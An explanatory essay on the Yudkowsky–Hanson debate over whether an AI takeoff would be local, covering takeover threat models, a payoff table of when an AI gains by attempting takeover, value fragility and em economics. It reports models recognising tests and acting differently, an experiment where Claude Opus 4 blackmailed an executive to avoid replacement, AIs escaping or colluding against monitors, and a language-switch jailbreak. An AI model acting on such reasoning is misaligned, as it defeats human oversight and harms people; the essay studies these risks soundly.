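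On 29 November Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. If the landscape is smooth, nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares. If it is steep, a leader that hoards its discoveries can pull away, but competitors that trade them will stay close together. If it has cliffs, trading does not help enough, because the next discovery alone may let its owner take over. He thought nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, was probably steep, and that AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that anyone who put AI so far outside normal experience needed a very good argument, and that he had not seen one yet.

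### Content or architecture

Whether AI has cliffs depends largely on how many deep ideas a mind needs. Hanson used "architecture" for the most important and least modular features of a system, and "content" for its many small, modular ones. A mind's content includes facts and habits of attention, such as knowing which patterns to look for. If a few architectural ideas provide most of a mind's power, one team may find one that everybody else lacks. A team is much less likely to collect by itself millions of useful pieces of content.

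Hanson's main example came from the career of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the early 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could change its own rules. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Eurisko improved for a while and then slowed down. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that his staff wrote by hand in a logical language. Hanson thought Lenat's conclusion was reasonable. He expected any serious AI project to import Cyc's content, because no other source was as large or as well integrated.

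Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random strings to see what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France would become a relation between meaningless symbols. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. The test shows that Cyc was connected to the world only through the people who read its output, but it doesn't measure how much content a better system would need.

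In 2010 Hanson compared minds with cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, but nobody has a theory that would let a planner build a much better New York in the desert. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and he thought minds also depended on many details being right.

He also calculated that if twenty insights each doubled an AI's effectiveness, the total gain would be about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough. To take over a world of roughly ten billion people, an AI might need ten billion times the capacity of one person, which would take 33 doublings from human level.

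Yudkowsky objected that minds do not add up in this way. Four chimpanzees are no match for one human, and ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred can do in a century. This is a serious problem for Hanson's calculation, which multiplies the number of people by the ability of each to get the ability of humanity. But specialists working together also achieve things that none of them could do alone, so the result could be too high or too low.

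### Supply chains and trade between AIs

Even a brilliant AI would need chips, electricity and machines. On 27 November Hanson reposted parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which argued that futurists imagine far too much self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies that make everything they need, though almost nobody is building colonies in Antarctica or under the sea, which would be easier. He suspected that self-sufficiency appeals to people because our ancestors lived in small tribes that supplied themselves. He wrote that isolated groups become more capable over time but remain far behind groups that trade.

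Yudkowsky also posted on the subject the same day. He argued that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because nobody then could make another. He thought a nanofactory would be more dangerous because it could build copies of itself, and solar cells to power them, from the material around it, so its owner would no longer need a supply chain.

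He did not think the first owner would necessarily win. A hundred groups might be working on the same technology, and their machines might learn to make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, with rivals close behind at every stage. The first owner would still have to design weapons and get them to work. His main claim was that races become less stable when nobody has to build new factories. Today, a laboratory that improves batteries by 50% gets a news story. If a country could rebuild all its weapons with the new battery in five minutes, the same result could cause a military crisis.

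An AI could do more than a nanofactory, because it could do research as well as manufacturing. Hanson was not convinced that automation would make production local, since different groups might automate different stages and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky replied that computers did most of their work on their own general-purpose chips and rarely sent hard problems to specialised machines elsewhere. This example now favours Hanson, because most chatbot users send their problems to specialised chips in distant data centres.

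Yudkowsky thought it would be very difficult for AIs to keep pace with each other by trading what they learn. He argued that if two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts about the apple are in different languages, even if they started from the same source code. AIs with different architectures would have even less in common. He noted that AI researchers in 2008 sometimes shared data but hardly ever shared what their programs had learned from it. It would therefore be much easier for an AI to improve itself than to sell the improvement to another AI, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them.

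Hanson answered on 6 December that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then converge. Early cars ran on steam as well as petrol, and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once customers and suppliers settle on a standard, anyone who keeps to an unusual design tends to fall behind. He expected commercial AI developers to share standards and content much more than academics, who got credit for new papers rather than compatible systems.

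### The 2011 debate

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. The motion was about how concentrated the gains would be more than how fast they would come.

Yudkowsky guessed that people needed about ten more major insights to understand intelligence. When Hanson argued that an AI in a basement would need a whole series of powerful architectural insights to take over the world, Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough. He also noted that his laptop ran at two billion cycles a second and his brain at about two hundred. Hanson accepted the difference but denied that it helped one team against another. Every competitor can buy fast chips, so only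 an advantage the others lack can make a takeoff local.

They disagreed in the same way about why humans outcompeted chimpanzees. Yudkowsky credited a better brain architecture. Hanson thought the main advantage was culture, which let people pass on and accumulate discoveries, and that chimpanzees could neither copy it nor usefully trade for it. His explanation matters here because rival AI companies can copy each other's advances and trade for them.

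Hanson described Silicon Valley, where companies accept that employees will take secrets to competitors because they learn their competitors' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky replied that companies either publish their research or keep it to themselves. He knew of no group of firms that traded secrets and withheld them from everyone else, and he thought that organisations willing to make the sacrifices secrecy requires could keep their secrets. His own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that others would publish theirs.

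They did agree that a faster takeoff favours the leader, but Hanson added that one has to compare its speed with the economy's growth rate, because a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. He also accepted one way a single team could suddenly get far ahead. A brain emulation that is nearly right is useless, so if the last missing piece arrived when computing was already cheap, its discoverers could run many copies at once. He considered that timing relatively unlikely.

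Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson counted this as a win but noted that people with contrarian views usually win such votes. The largest change was that about twenty people stopped taking a side, which was probably reasonable because the dispute was over how many undiscovered ideas exist.

Some who took Hanson's side argued against rapid self-improvement, which leaves open who would get the benefits if it happened anyway. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way if it came at all. He argued that clever people do not seem to make themselves cleverer and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

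### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's DeepMind published a program that seemed to test the dispute over content directly. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. After three days of training it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). The earlier version had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, the year before.

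In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program did better after DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. It was also simpler than its predecessors, with one neural network instead of two. He argued that if AI needed many components from many suppliers, a single laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead. He added that the program had not redesigned itself, so progress could be startlingly fast even without recursive self-improvement.

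Hanson replied that computer scientists had long been finding simple, general tools with superhuman abilities. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and standard statistical methods such as linear regression can beat human judgement at many predictions. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted it was close to the last one general AI would need.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that an AI always needs human content, but we can learn much less from it about tasks outside games. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and tell at once who has won, so the program could make its own training data, about 4.9 million games in three days. Nobody can simulate a company, a disease or a war that well. Yudkowsky expected this objection and thought it also had to assume that an AI fast enough to replace centuries of human learning in three days would still be slow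 to learn facts about the world. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

DeepMind described its method in *Nature*, and less than seven months later, in May 2018, Facebook released a program of the same kind that beat top professionals. Facebook trained it on about 2,000 graphics chips. In 2019 the programmer David Wu reported that his program, KataGo, had overtaken Facebook's after nineteen days of training on fewer than thirty chips. So the main idea spread within months, and the need for expensive hardware lasted less than two years. But DeepMind had chosen to publish, and a seven-month lead would matter a great deal if a takeoff lasted only a few weeks.

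### What language models have settled

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models that combined a simple, general architecture with a lot of computing power and beat many specialised programs. Larger models have since made this pattern much clearer, which counts against some of Hanson's predictions. In 2008 he had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. He had also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learn mostly from ordinary writing, and their developers didn't need Cyc.

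Hanson had also expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before any single program passed the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test by having judges chat with a person and a program at the same time and decide which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Yudkowsky's forecast was better here. He had written that an AI able to do something like biology research would need a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs, and that a crowd of narrow specialists was unlikely to develop that ability first.

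Hanson was right, however, that an AI would have to inherit a vast amount of human content. Language models read trillions of words before they become useful, and their developers then pay experts to write examples and grade answers. Hanson also observed that AI usually advances when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods on a larger scale, which describes the past decade well. Yudkowsky had expected a small team to succeed through deep understanding of intelligence, and had said he was emphatically not using neural networks. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the predictions both men made along the way, found that they had done about equally well or that Hanson had done much better, depending on how much weight each topic gets.

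The evidence on lumpy innovations is better for Yudkowsky. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would change his view of intelligence if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. An earlier study had estimated that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that improvement and could explain a factor of about 6,900. Most of that came from a single change, when developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. The transformer's advantage also grew with the amount of computing power.

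The transformer was a lumpy innovation, but it did not produce a local takeoff. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, a much smaller company, had the first great commercial success with it. The whole industry then adopted it, as Hanson's argument about standards would suggest. Someone who accepts that a few ideas matter enormously still needs a reason to think that one project could keep them to itself.

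### How long leads last

Rivals have usually caught up with a new ability within months. The table shows when a company announced or released each system and when a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, reached a similar level.

| Ability | First system | Open-weight system | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General performance of the original GPT-4 | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |
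| Reasoning at length before answering | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4 months |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, but broader measurements give similar results. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The leading companies are closer still. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the top two models had shrunk from 4.9% to 0.7% in a year on a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

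Secrecy has not helped much so far. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still produced a comparable model in four months and then published its method. Researchers also carry ideas between jobs, as Hanson said they would. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired about a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new superintelligence laboratory.

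Companies can also copy what a rival's model has learned by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on a thousand questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The Alibaba model must already have had most of the ability it needed, so this method could bring out that ability with little computation but could not build a leading model from nothing. Distillation has become common enough to worry the leading companies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

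Distillation is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that AIs could not trade what they had learned. Language models may have very different internal representations of an apple, but they can all write about apples in English, and other models can learn from that text. He was closer to the truth about trading thoughts directly. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, but generally only if both had started as copies of the same model.

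All these ways of catching up work best when the leader sells or describes what it has. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave access only to selected organisations so they could make their software more secure. It released a model of the same class to the public in June. Until then, rivals without access to Mythos Preview could not distil it, while Anthropic's staff could use it. The two-month delay was short, but published comparisons can underestimate a lead when the leader holds back a model.

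The delay matters more if AI speeds up research. Suppose a company is three months ahead and its private AI lets it work 1.7 times as fast as its rivals. After a year, its lead will be more than eleven months, measured at the rivals' pace. If the rivals have equally useful AIs of their own, the lead will not grow. Anthropic's evidence that its models have accelerated its research does not settle which of these will happen, because we can infer little from it about how much other companies' models help them.

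A company that keeps its best models private also gives up revenue that it needs to buy chips, which it cannot make itself. Nvidia and Google design most of the chips that the leading American companies use, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Some companies also own parts of their competitors. In 2025 Google held about 14% of Anthropic, which uses Google's chips, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI. Hanson had listed shared ownership and dependence on suppliers among the things that reduce a winner's advantage.

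Yudkowsky's argument holds only if an AI can escape this dependence, either by making its own hardware or by getting far enough ahead on the hardware it already has. No company has yet built an AI that can replace the chip industry. The second route is harder to rule out, because a data centre full of chips keeps working after its suppliers stop selling, and better software can make the same chips do more.

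## The danger of a single AI with the wrong goals

Yudkowsky did not think that an AI that pulled away from the rest of the world had to harm anyone, but he expected harm by default. His reasons amount to four premises:

1. After a local takeoff, one AI has the option of taking over the world.
2. Most goals that an AI might have favour using that option, since more matter, energy and security help with almost anything.
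3. Human values are a narrow target, which the AI's makers will miss unless they know exactly what they are doing.
4. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, because no rival is strong enough and the makers do not get a second attempt.

If all four premises are true, an AI with slightly wrong goals takes everything within reach, including the atoms in human bodies, and uses it for something no human would value. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of disaster after a local takeoff at about 66%. To reach 95%, they would need to give each premise almost 99%.

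### Ten for trading, a thousand for taking over

Yudkowsky argued briefly that most goals favour a takeover. In a comment on Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* (2008), a post warning people not to treat new technologies as wars, he imagined an unFriendly AI that had just gained a decisive lead. It would get 10 "utilons", or units of whatever it wants, by sharing its technology and trading, but 1,000 by taking over the universe, so he expected it to take over. The next day, he gave as examples AIs that only want to make paperclips or sort pebbles.

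Hanson replied that an AI would of course fight if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined the word. He had a point, because the example assumes much of its conclusion. The 1,000 comes with no risk, so the example applies only to an AI with a lead so large that it cannot lose.

With a smaller lead, the AI's takeover attempt might fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails, people shut the AI down and it gets nothing. Trying is then worth 1,000p on average, which is more than the 10 it gets from trade whenever p is above 1%. More generally, if trade is worth T, a successful takeover W and a failed one F, the AI does better on average by trying when p is greater than (T − F)/(W − F). The figures below are invented, like Yudkowsky's, but they show how much the threshold can vary with circumstances.

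| Situation | Trade | Success | Failure | Trying pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's payoffs, with nothing for failure | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| A fight with rivals would destroy most of the prize | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Failure would cost the AI things it already has | 10 | 1,000 | −500 | 34% |
| The law gives the AI a large and secure income | 400 | 1,000 | 0 | 40% |
| The AI can get nearly all it wants by trading | 10 | 12 | 0 | 83% |
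| Its makers are about to replace it | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Rivals matter even more because they lower p, the AI's chance of winning. An AI facing a hundred others of equal strength, each with its own reasons to resist, may have almost no chance.

The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein concentrate on what an AI can gain from peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they use game theory to argue that humans and AIs will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would change little on its own, presumably because an AI with only that right would have nothing to lose by fighting except its safety.

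Takeoff speed affects how quickly the numbers in the table change. In a slow takeoff, p might take ten years to rise from almost nothing to 90%. People would have time to build rivals and pass laws, and they would see many generations of AI with a poor chance of success, some of which might try anyway and fail. In a local foom, p could go from almost nothing to nearly 1 in a week, with the laws and rivals unchanged.

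An AI that gains power slowly may still give no warning before it tries to take over. If success is worth 1,000 to the AI and it has a 5% chance today, it gets 50 on average by trying now. If it expects a 90% chance next year, it does far better by trading quietly until then. But waiting makes sense only if the AI expects to stay in use with its goals unchanged, and AI companies usually replace their models within a year or two. An AI that expects to be replaced has little to gain from peace, so it may try even if its chance of success is very small.

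### A narrow target

Yudkowsky made his case about values most directly in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009). He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky described minds whose makers got almost everything right and still lost nearly all the value. His main example is a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery, or helped a friend, without doing either. He also described a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he admitted he did not know whether such a mind is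 possible.

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would find endless repetition pointless only if it already disliked repetition. A mind that maximises some quantity has a reason to try new things while it might still find something better. After that, it does best by repeating the best thing it has found. Evolution gave people a taste for novelty for its own sake, and he saw no reason why other minds should share it.

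Yudkowsky welcomed a future unlike the present, with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not imagine, but he thought it would come about only if something that valued such a galaxy steered towards it. He objected to Hanson's relaxed attitude to changing values for the same reason. In December 2008 he asked Hanson what would be good about a future in which almost nobody valued what was good in it. Hanson offered the example of ems who are only mildly upset at death because many recent copies of them live on. He could see why they would feel that way. But those ems are descended from people and have reasons a person can follow, so the example doesn't help much with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

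Yudkowsky's examples are most convincing if one mind remakes everything to fit its own goals. Every generation inherits its parents' values imperfectly, yet the world has not become worthless, partly because nobody has been able to impose their own values on everyone else. People who shared the world with a mind that lacked boredom could keep making new things, and could object if it tried to stop them. The fragility of value is therefore much more dangerous after a local takeoff than before one.

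Language models have made it less likely that an AI will fail to understand human values. In 2008 it was reasonable to worry that programmers would forget to include boredom in the list of values they gave an AI. Today's models learn from human writing and can explain why an endless loop of one experience would be horrible. But an AI that understands human values may not act on them, and developers still have no reliable way to look inside a model and see what goals its training has produced.

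### Friendly projects, friendly products and the limits of testing

On 5 December 2008 Hanson tried to find out which kind of unfriendliness worried Yudkowsky. He began with Imperial, a board game set in the First World War in which players are bankers who lend to the warring nations. A banker whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson thought competing AI projects could similarly reduce conflict by buying shares in each other. Such deals addressed what he called project friendliness, meaning how unequal a race would leave the competitors and how the winners would treat the losers. He distinguished this from product friendliness, which concerned whether the AIs or ems would cooperate with their makers or rebel.

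Yudkowsky said at once that he meant the products. Hanson thought developers had strong reasons to avoid a rebellion, so the most likely cause of one was poor judgement by leaders who overestimated their control. He allowed that a project might keep most of the gains from success while the rest of the world bore much of the loss from a disaster, which could justify some regulation. But he wrote that if every project agreed the danger was serious, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. He suggested that prediction markets might help projects reach that agreement.

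Yudkowsky did not think this would work. A self-improving AI might change itself a billion times, and would have to keep the same final goals throughout. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging those goals, and nothing repaired the damage, the overall chance of damage would be 63%. To bring that below 1%, each change would have to be about a hundred times safer. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because an AI that cared about its goals would check its own changes. But the checks would preserve whatever goals it started with, including wrong ones.

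He also argued that tests could not settle what those goals were. Someone who tests a thousand bolts can predict how others from the same batch will perform under similar loads. But tests on an AI that people can still switch off do not resemble the situation that matters, in which they no longer can. An AI's behavior can also change while its goals stay the same. In Yudkowsky's payoff example, the AI trades with people when its chance of a successful takeover is 0.1% and turns on them when that chance reaches 5%.

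Hanson asked why AI makers would learn nothing useful about their AIs' later values by watching them develop through near-human levels and slowing them down where necessary. They would certainly learn something, because early tests could catch AIs that are impatient, careless or bad at pretending, and the makers could learn how those faults arose. But Hanson's proposal requires every leading project to slow down, and it requires time to observe the AIs, which makers would have little of if a takeoff passed through the human range in days.

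Today's developers test their models at roughly human level, but the models often recognise the tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. In an Anthropic experiment the same year, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. In February 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that the results would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI had more success in December 2025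 with tests made from real user conversations. Its models rarely recognised these, and the results were a useful guide to misbehaviour after release. That supports Hanson's approach for everyday faults, but ordinary conversations don't give a model a real chance to take over the world.

### Hanson's case for trade, law and low odds

Hanson did not think peace depended on AIs having kind values. On 9 December 2008 he pointed out that economists usually assume people are selfish, yet their models still contain plenty of cooperation. He thought a global economy could survive among truly selfish creatures, though they might have to spend somewhat more on policing. AIs might even be better partners than people, because they could let others inspect their minds to prove they meant to keep a promise. He expected property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace and to leave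 even unproductive survivors from our time a tiny share of an enormous income, which would be plenty to live on.

Yudkowsky thought that the ability to read each other's source code would let a community of AIs exclude humans from the system. Hanson's models show that selfish agents can keep agreements with one another, but not that those agreements will include everybody.

Guive Assadi, who defends Hanson's kind of solution in *The case for AI property rights*, accepts that AIs will respect the existing system only while they would lose more than they gain by switching to another, such as property rights for AIs alone or for anyone with a superhuman ability to coordinate. The temptation to switch depends on how much people own. If people hold a thousandth of a very rich economy, AIs gain little by taking it, and each AI has to worry that its own property might be next. At the start of a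 takeoff, however, people own nearly everything, so AIs would gain much more by taking it.

None of this restrains an AI that has no equals, and Hanson did not say it would. He had already told Yudkowsky that if the premises held, he accepted the strategy of trying to be first with a Friendly AI and might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

Hanson still thought those premises very unlikely in July 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, whose podcast Doom Debates is about the risk of human extinction from AI. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Shapira put it at around 50%.

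Shapira explains Hanson's figure in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Hanson counted seven assumptions behind the foom story, including that an AI quickly improves by orders of magnitude, that its goals do not match human ones, and that nobody notices and shuts it down in time. If each has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.8%. Shapira objected that they are not independent. If an AI has become thousands of times more capable and wants something its makers do not, their monitoring has probably failed already. If the first assumption has a 50% chance and each of the other six has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the total is 27%. Multiplying the probabilities is reliable only if one estimates each of them assuming the earlier steps have happened.

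Hanson also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that one mind could have far more of than everyone else. As in 2011, he credited human success mainly to culture. He compared powerful AIs to corporations, which can already do far more than any individual. People live with corporations because corporations compete with each other and have to obey the law. Shapira replied that corporations still rely on human brains to think, and that an AI able to make a billion copies of itself, each better than the best human at everything, would be a different kind of competitor.

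Their other main disagreement was about warning signs. Hanson judges AI progress by how many jobs machines have taken over, and by that measure he thought human-level AI could be a century away. He still expected the economy to jump to a new growth mode eventually, but he thought people would see the jump begin in the data and could deal with problems as they became more concrete. Shapira compared this to a species of tiger waiting until the industrial revolution to start evolving a defence. The evidence from 2026 favours Shapira. METR found AI research speeding up inside Anthropic while the world economy was still growing at its usual rate, so someone who watched only the economy would have missed the change that matters most for a takeoff.

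### Whether the argument still needs a foom

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AIs without understanding the result, that training for general ability will produce goals nobody intended, and that a superintelligence with such goals will remove humanity as a competitor for resources. They want governments to stop the race towards superintelligence and to make it illegal to own more than eight of 2024's most powerful chips without international monitoring.

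The book contains little about recursive self-improvement. In its main story, a company called Galvanic lets an AI named Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new method that runs much more of its thinking in parallel. Sable's reasoning drifts into concepts that the company's alarms do not detect, and it finds a way to escape. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that cannot improve itself much until humanity has lost control. They also say that the story could have had thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting, like the patient AI in the payoff example, for the day when they could win.

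If there were many AIs, people might hope to have them monitor one another. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this plan crazy on its face, because people who cannot make one trustworthy AI would have to get good results from a clever arrangement of untrustworthy ones. They expect the AIs to collude easily. Hanson would reply that people already use markets and courts to get useful results from others whose motives they do not trust. Whether the plan would work depends on whether the AIs could reach agreements that leave humans out, and neither side had any AIs to test this on in 2008.

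In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Clara Collier argues that its case still depends on a sudden jump in capability. She focuses on the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. If AIs improve gradually, she argues, developers will have many chances to learn from AIs that are nearly as capable, and those lessons would be useless only if there were a sharp break between those AIs and the dangerous one. She reports that Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

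Harms compares the situation to stopping an asteroid headed for Earth. Engineers have built spacecraft and know a lot about steering them, so their earlier work is relevant, but they have only one mission, and if it fails, everyone dies. An AI that tries to take over and fails may teach its makers something, but they still have no experience with one that can succeed. He thinks present work on alignment is useful but insufficient.

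In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to say the book needs a classic foom, but still thought it needs some kind of radical discontinuity. She complained that Sable, the AI in the book, acquires the ability and the desire to escape in a single night. Another commenter replied that earlier models in the book had similar thoughts, and that Sable is the first clever enough to act on them. Collier asked why studying the earlier models would not then help to contain Sable.

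The book answers that safety measures often fail when the setting changes. In 2022, developers trained models, mostly in English, to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. But people survived this failure, and once they had discovered it they could train the next model in more languages.

Collier also doubts that a single level of intelligence lets an AI take over the world. Biologists told her that the engineered organisms in takeover stories would need many rounds of slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs are better than human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone, and what happens in that range would depend on how people and their other AIs respond. So premise 4 is true almost by definition of an AI that has already won, but we can infer little from it about how many useful failures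 will come first.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a lot of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he thinks the world may have changed a lot before anyone builds one. By then, researchers may have worked with powerful AIs for years and seen them do serious damage. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on these changes making no difference to the outcome, and Shlegeris thinks they hardly argue for that. He used to expect a sudden takeoff himself, and began to change his mind about five years before writing the piece.

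Some people still expect the original version. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that language models are not the type of AI to worry about most. He expects researchers to find a more powerful approach, which could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. In the scenario AI 2027, AIs do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. If Byrnes is right, a sharp local takeoff could happen even without recursive self-improvement, and the years of experience with language models might be of little use. As he says himself, such a fast jump would be very different from how AI has developed so far.

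The philosopher William MacAskill has put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he asks how anyone can be so confident that present work, even with help from AIs of roughly human ability, is insufficient. He favours many smaller measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. His best guess is that once AIs do all AI research, they will make three to five years' progress in one year, though he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger explosion. He thinks his view of takeoff speed may explain much of why he is more optimistic than Shulman about the danger.

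## The danger of a crowded economy of copied minds

Even if no single AI or project wins a takeoff, most people could lose the ability to earn a living. Hanson explained how in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 essay for the futurist magazine *Extropy*. He thought that designing a mind might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, and that copying one might be easier. He compared copying a mind to moving software to a new kind of computer, which programmers can do without knowing how the software works if they understand its programming language.

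### Copying until wages match costs

Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer who has become an em. She has no wish for more people like herself, but an investor offers to pay for a copy. She will agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires some minimum income. If lawyers earn more than that, the copy can borrow money to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps agreeing until there are so many lawyers that their wages have fallen to her minimum. Other ems may refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing ones are enough to fill the profession. Many of the original lawyers lose their work, and a large share of the lawyers still working are copies of her.

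Factories could produce new ems as fast as they could build computers, and each em would start with an adult's skills. Ordinary workers cannot multiply that quickly. A new lawyer takes about 25 years to raise and train, and for the last few centuries the economy has grown faster than the population.

Hanson expected the minimum to fall as well. Ems who valued life even when it was hard would accept lower wages, so they would get more of the work and be copied more. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". He expected ems to give up any pleasure that did not make them more productive in the long run, but he did not think they would become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money.

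An em in a virtual world needs little besides a computer and electricity, so the lowest wage it can survive on falls as computers get cheaper. A 2026 memo on LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that running one em at human speed would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the em would cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times the $200 an hour that a senior professional costs. If the software already existed and computing costs halved every two years, ems would match the professional's cost after about fifteen years.

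The table shows what might happen next in a small economy whose people work a million hours a week at $200 an hour. It assumes that all work is alike, that land and machinery stay fixed, and that output is proportional to hours worked raised to the power 0.6. Workers then always receive 60% of output, and the hourly wage is $200 / H^0.4, where H is the number of hours worked per week, in millions. Owners add ems until the wage equals the hourly cost of running one.

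| Years from the start | Running cost and wage, per hour | Hours worked per week | Weekly output | Weekly income of owners of land and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $200 | 1 million | $333 million | $133 million |
| 17 | $100 | 5.7 million | $943 million | $377 million |
| 22 | $20 | 316 million | $10.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 29 | $2 | 100 billion | $333 billion | $133 billion |

By the last row, wages have fallen by 99% and output has risen a thousandfold. A person who works forty hours a week earns $80, while the owners of land and machinery earn a thousand times what they did before. Together, the ems earn 60% of output but spend it on their computers. The example exaggerates the fall in wages, because ems would also build more machinery to work with.

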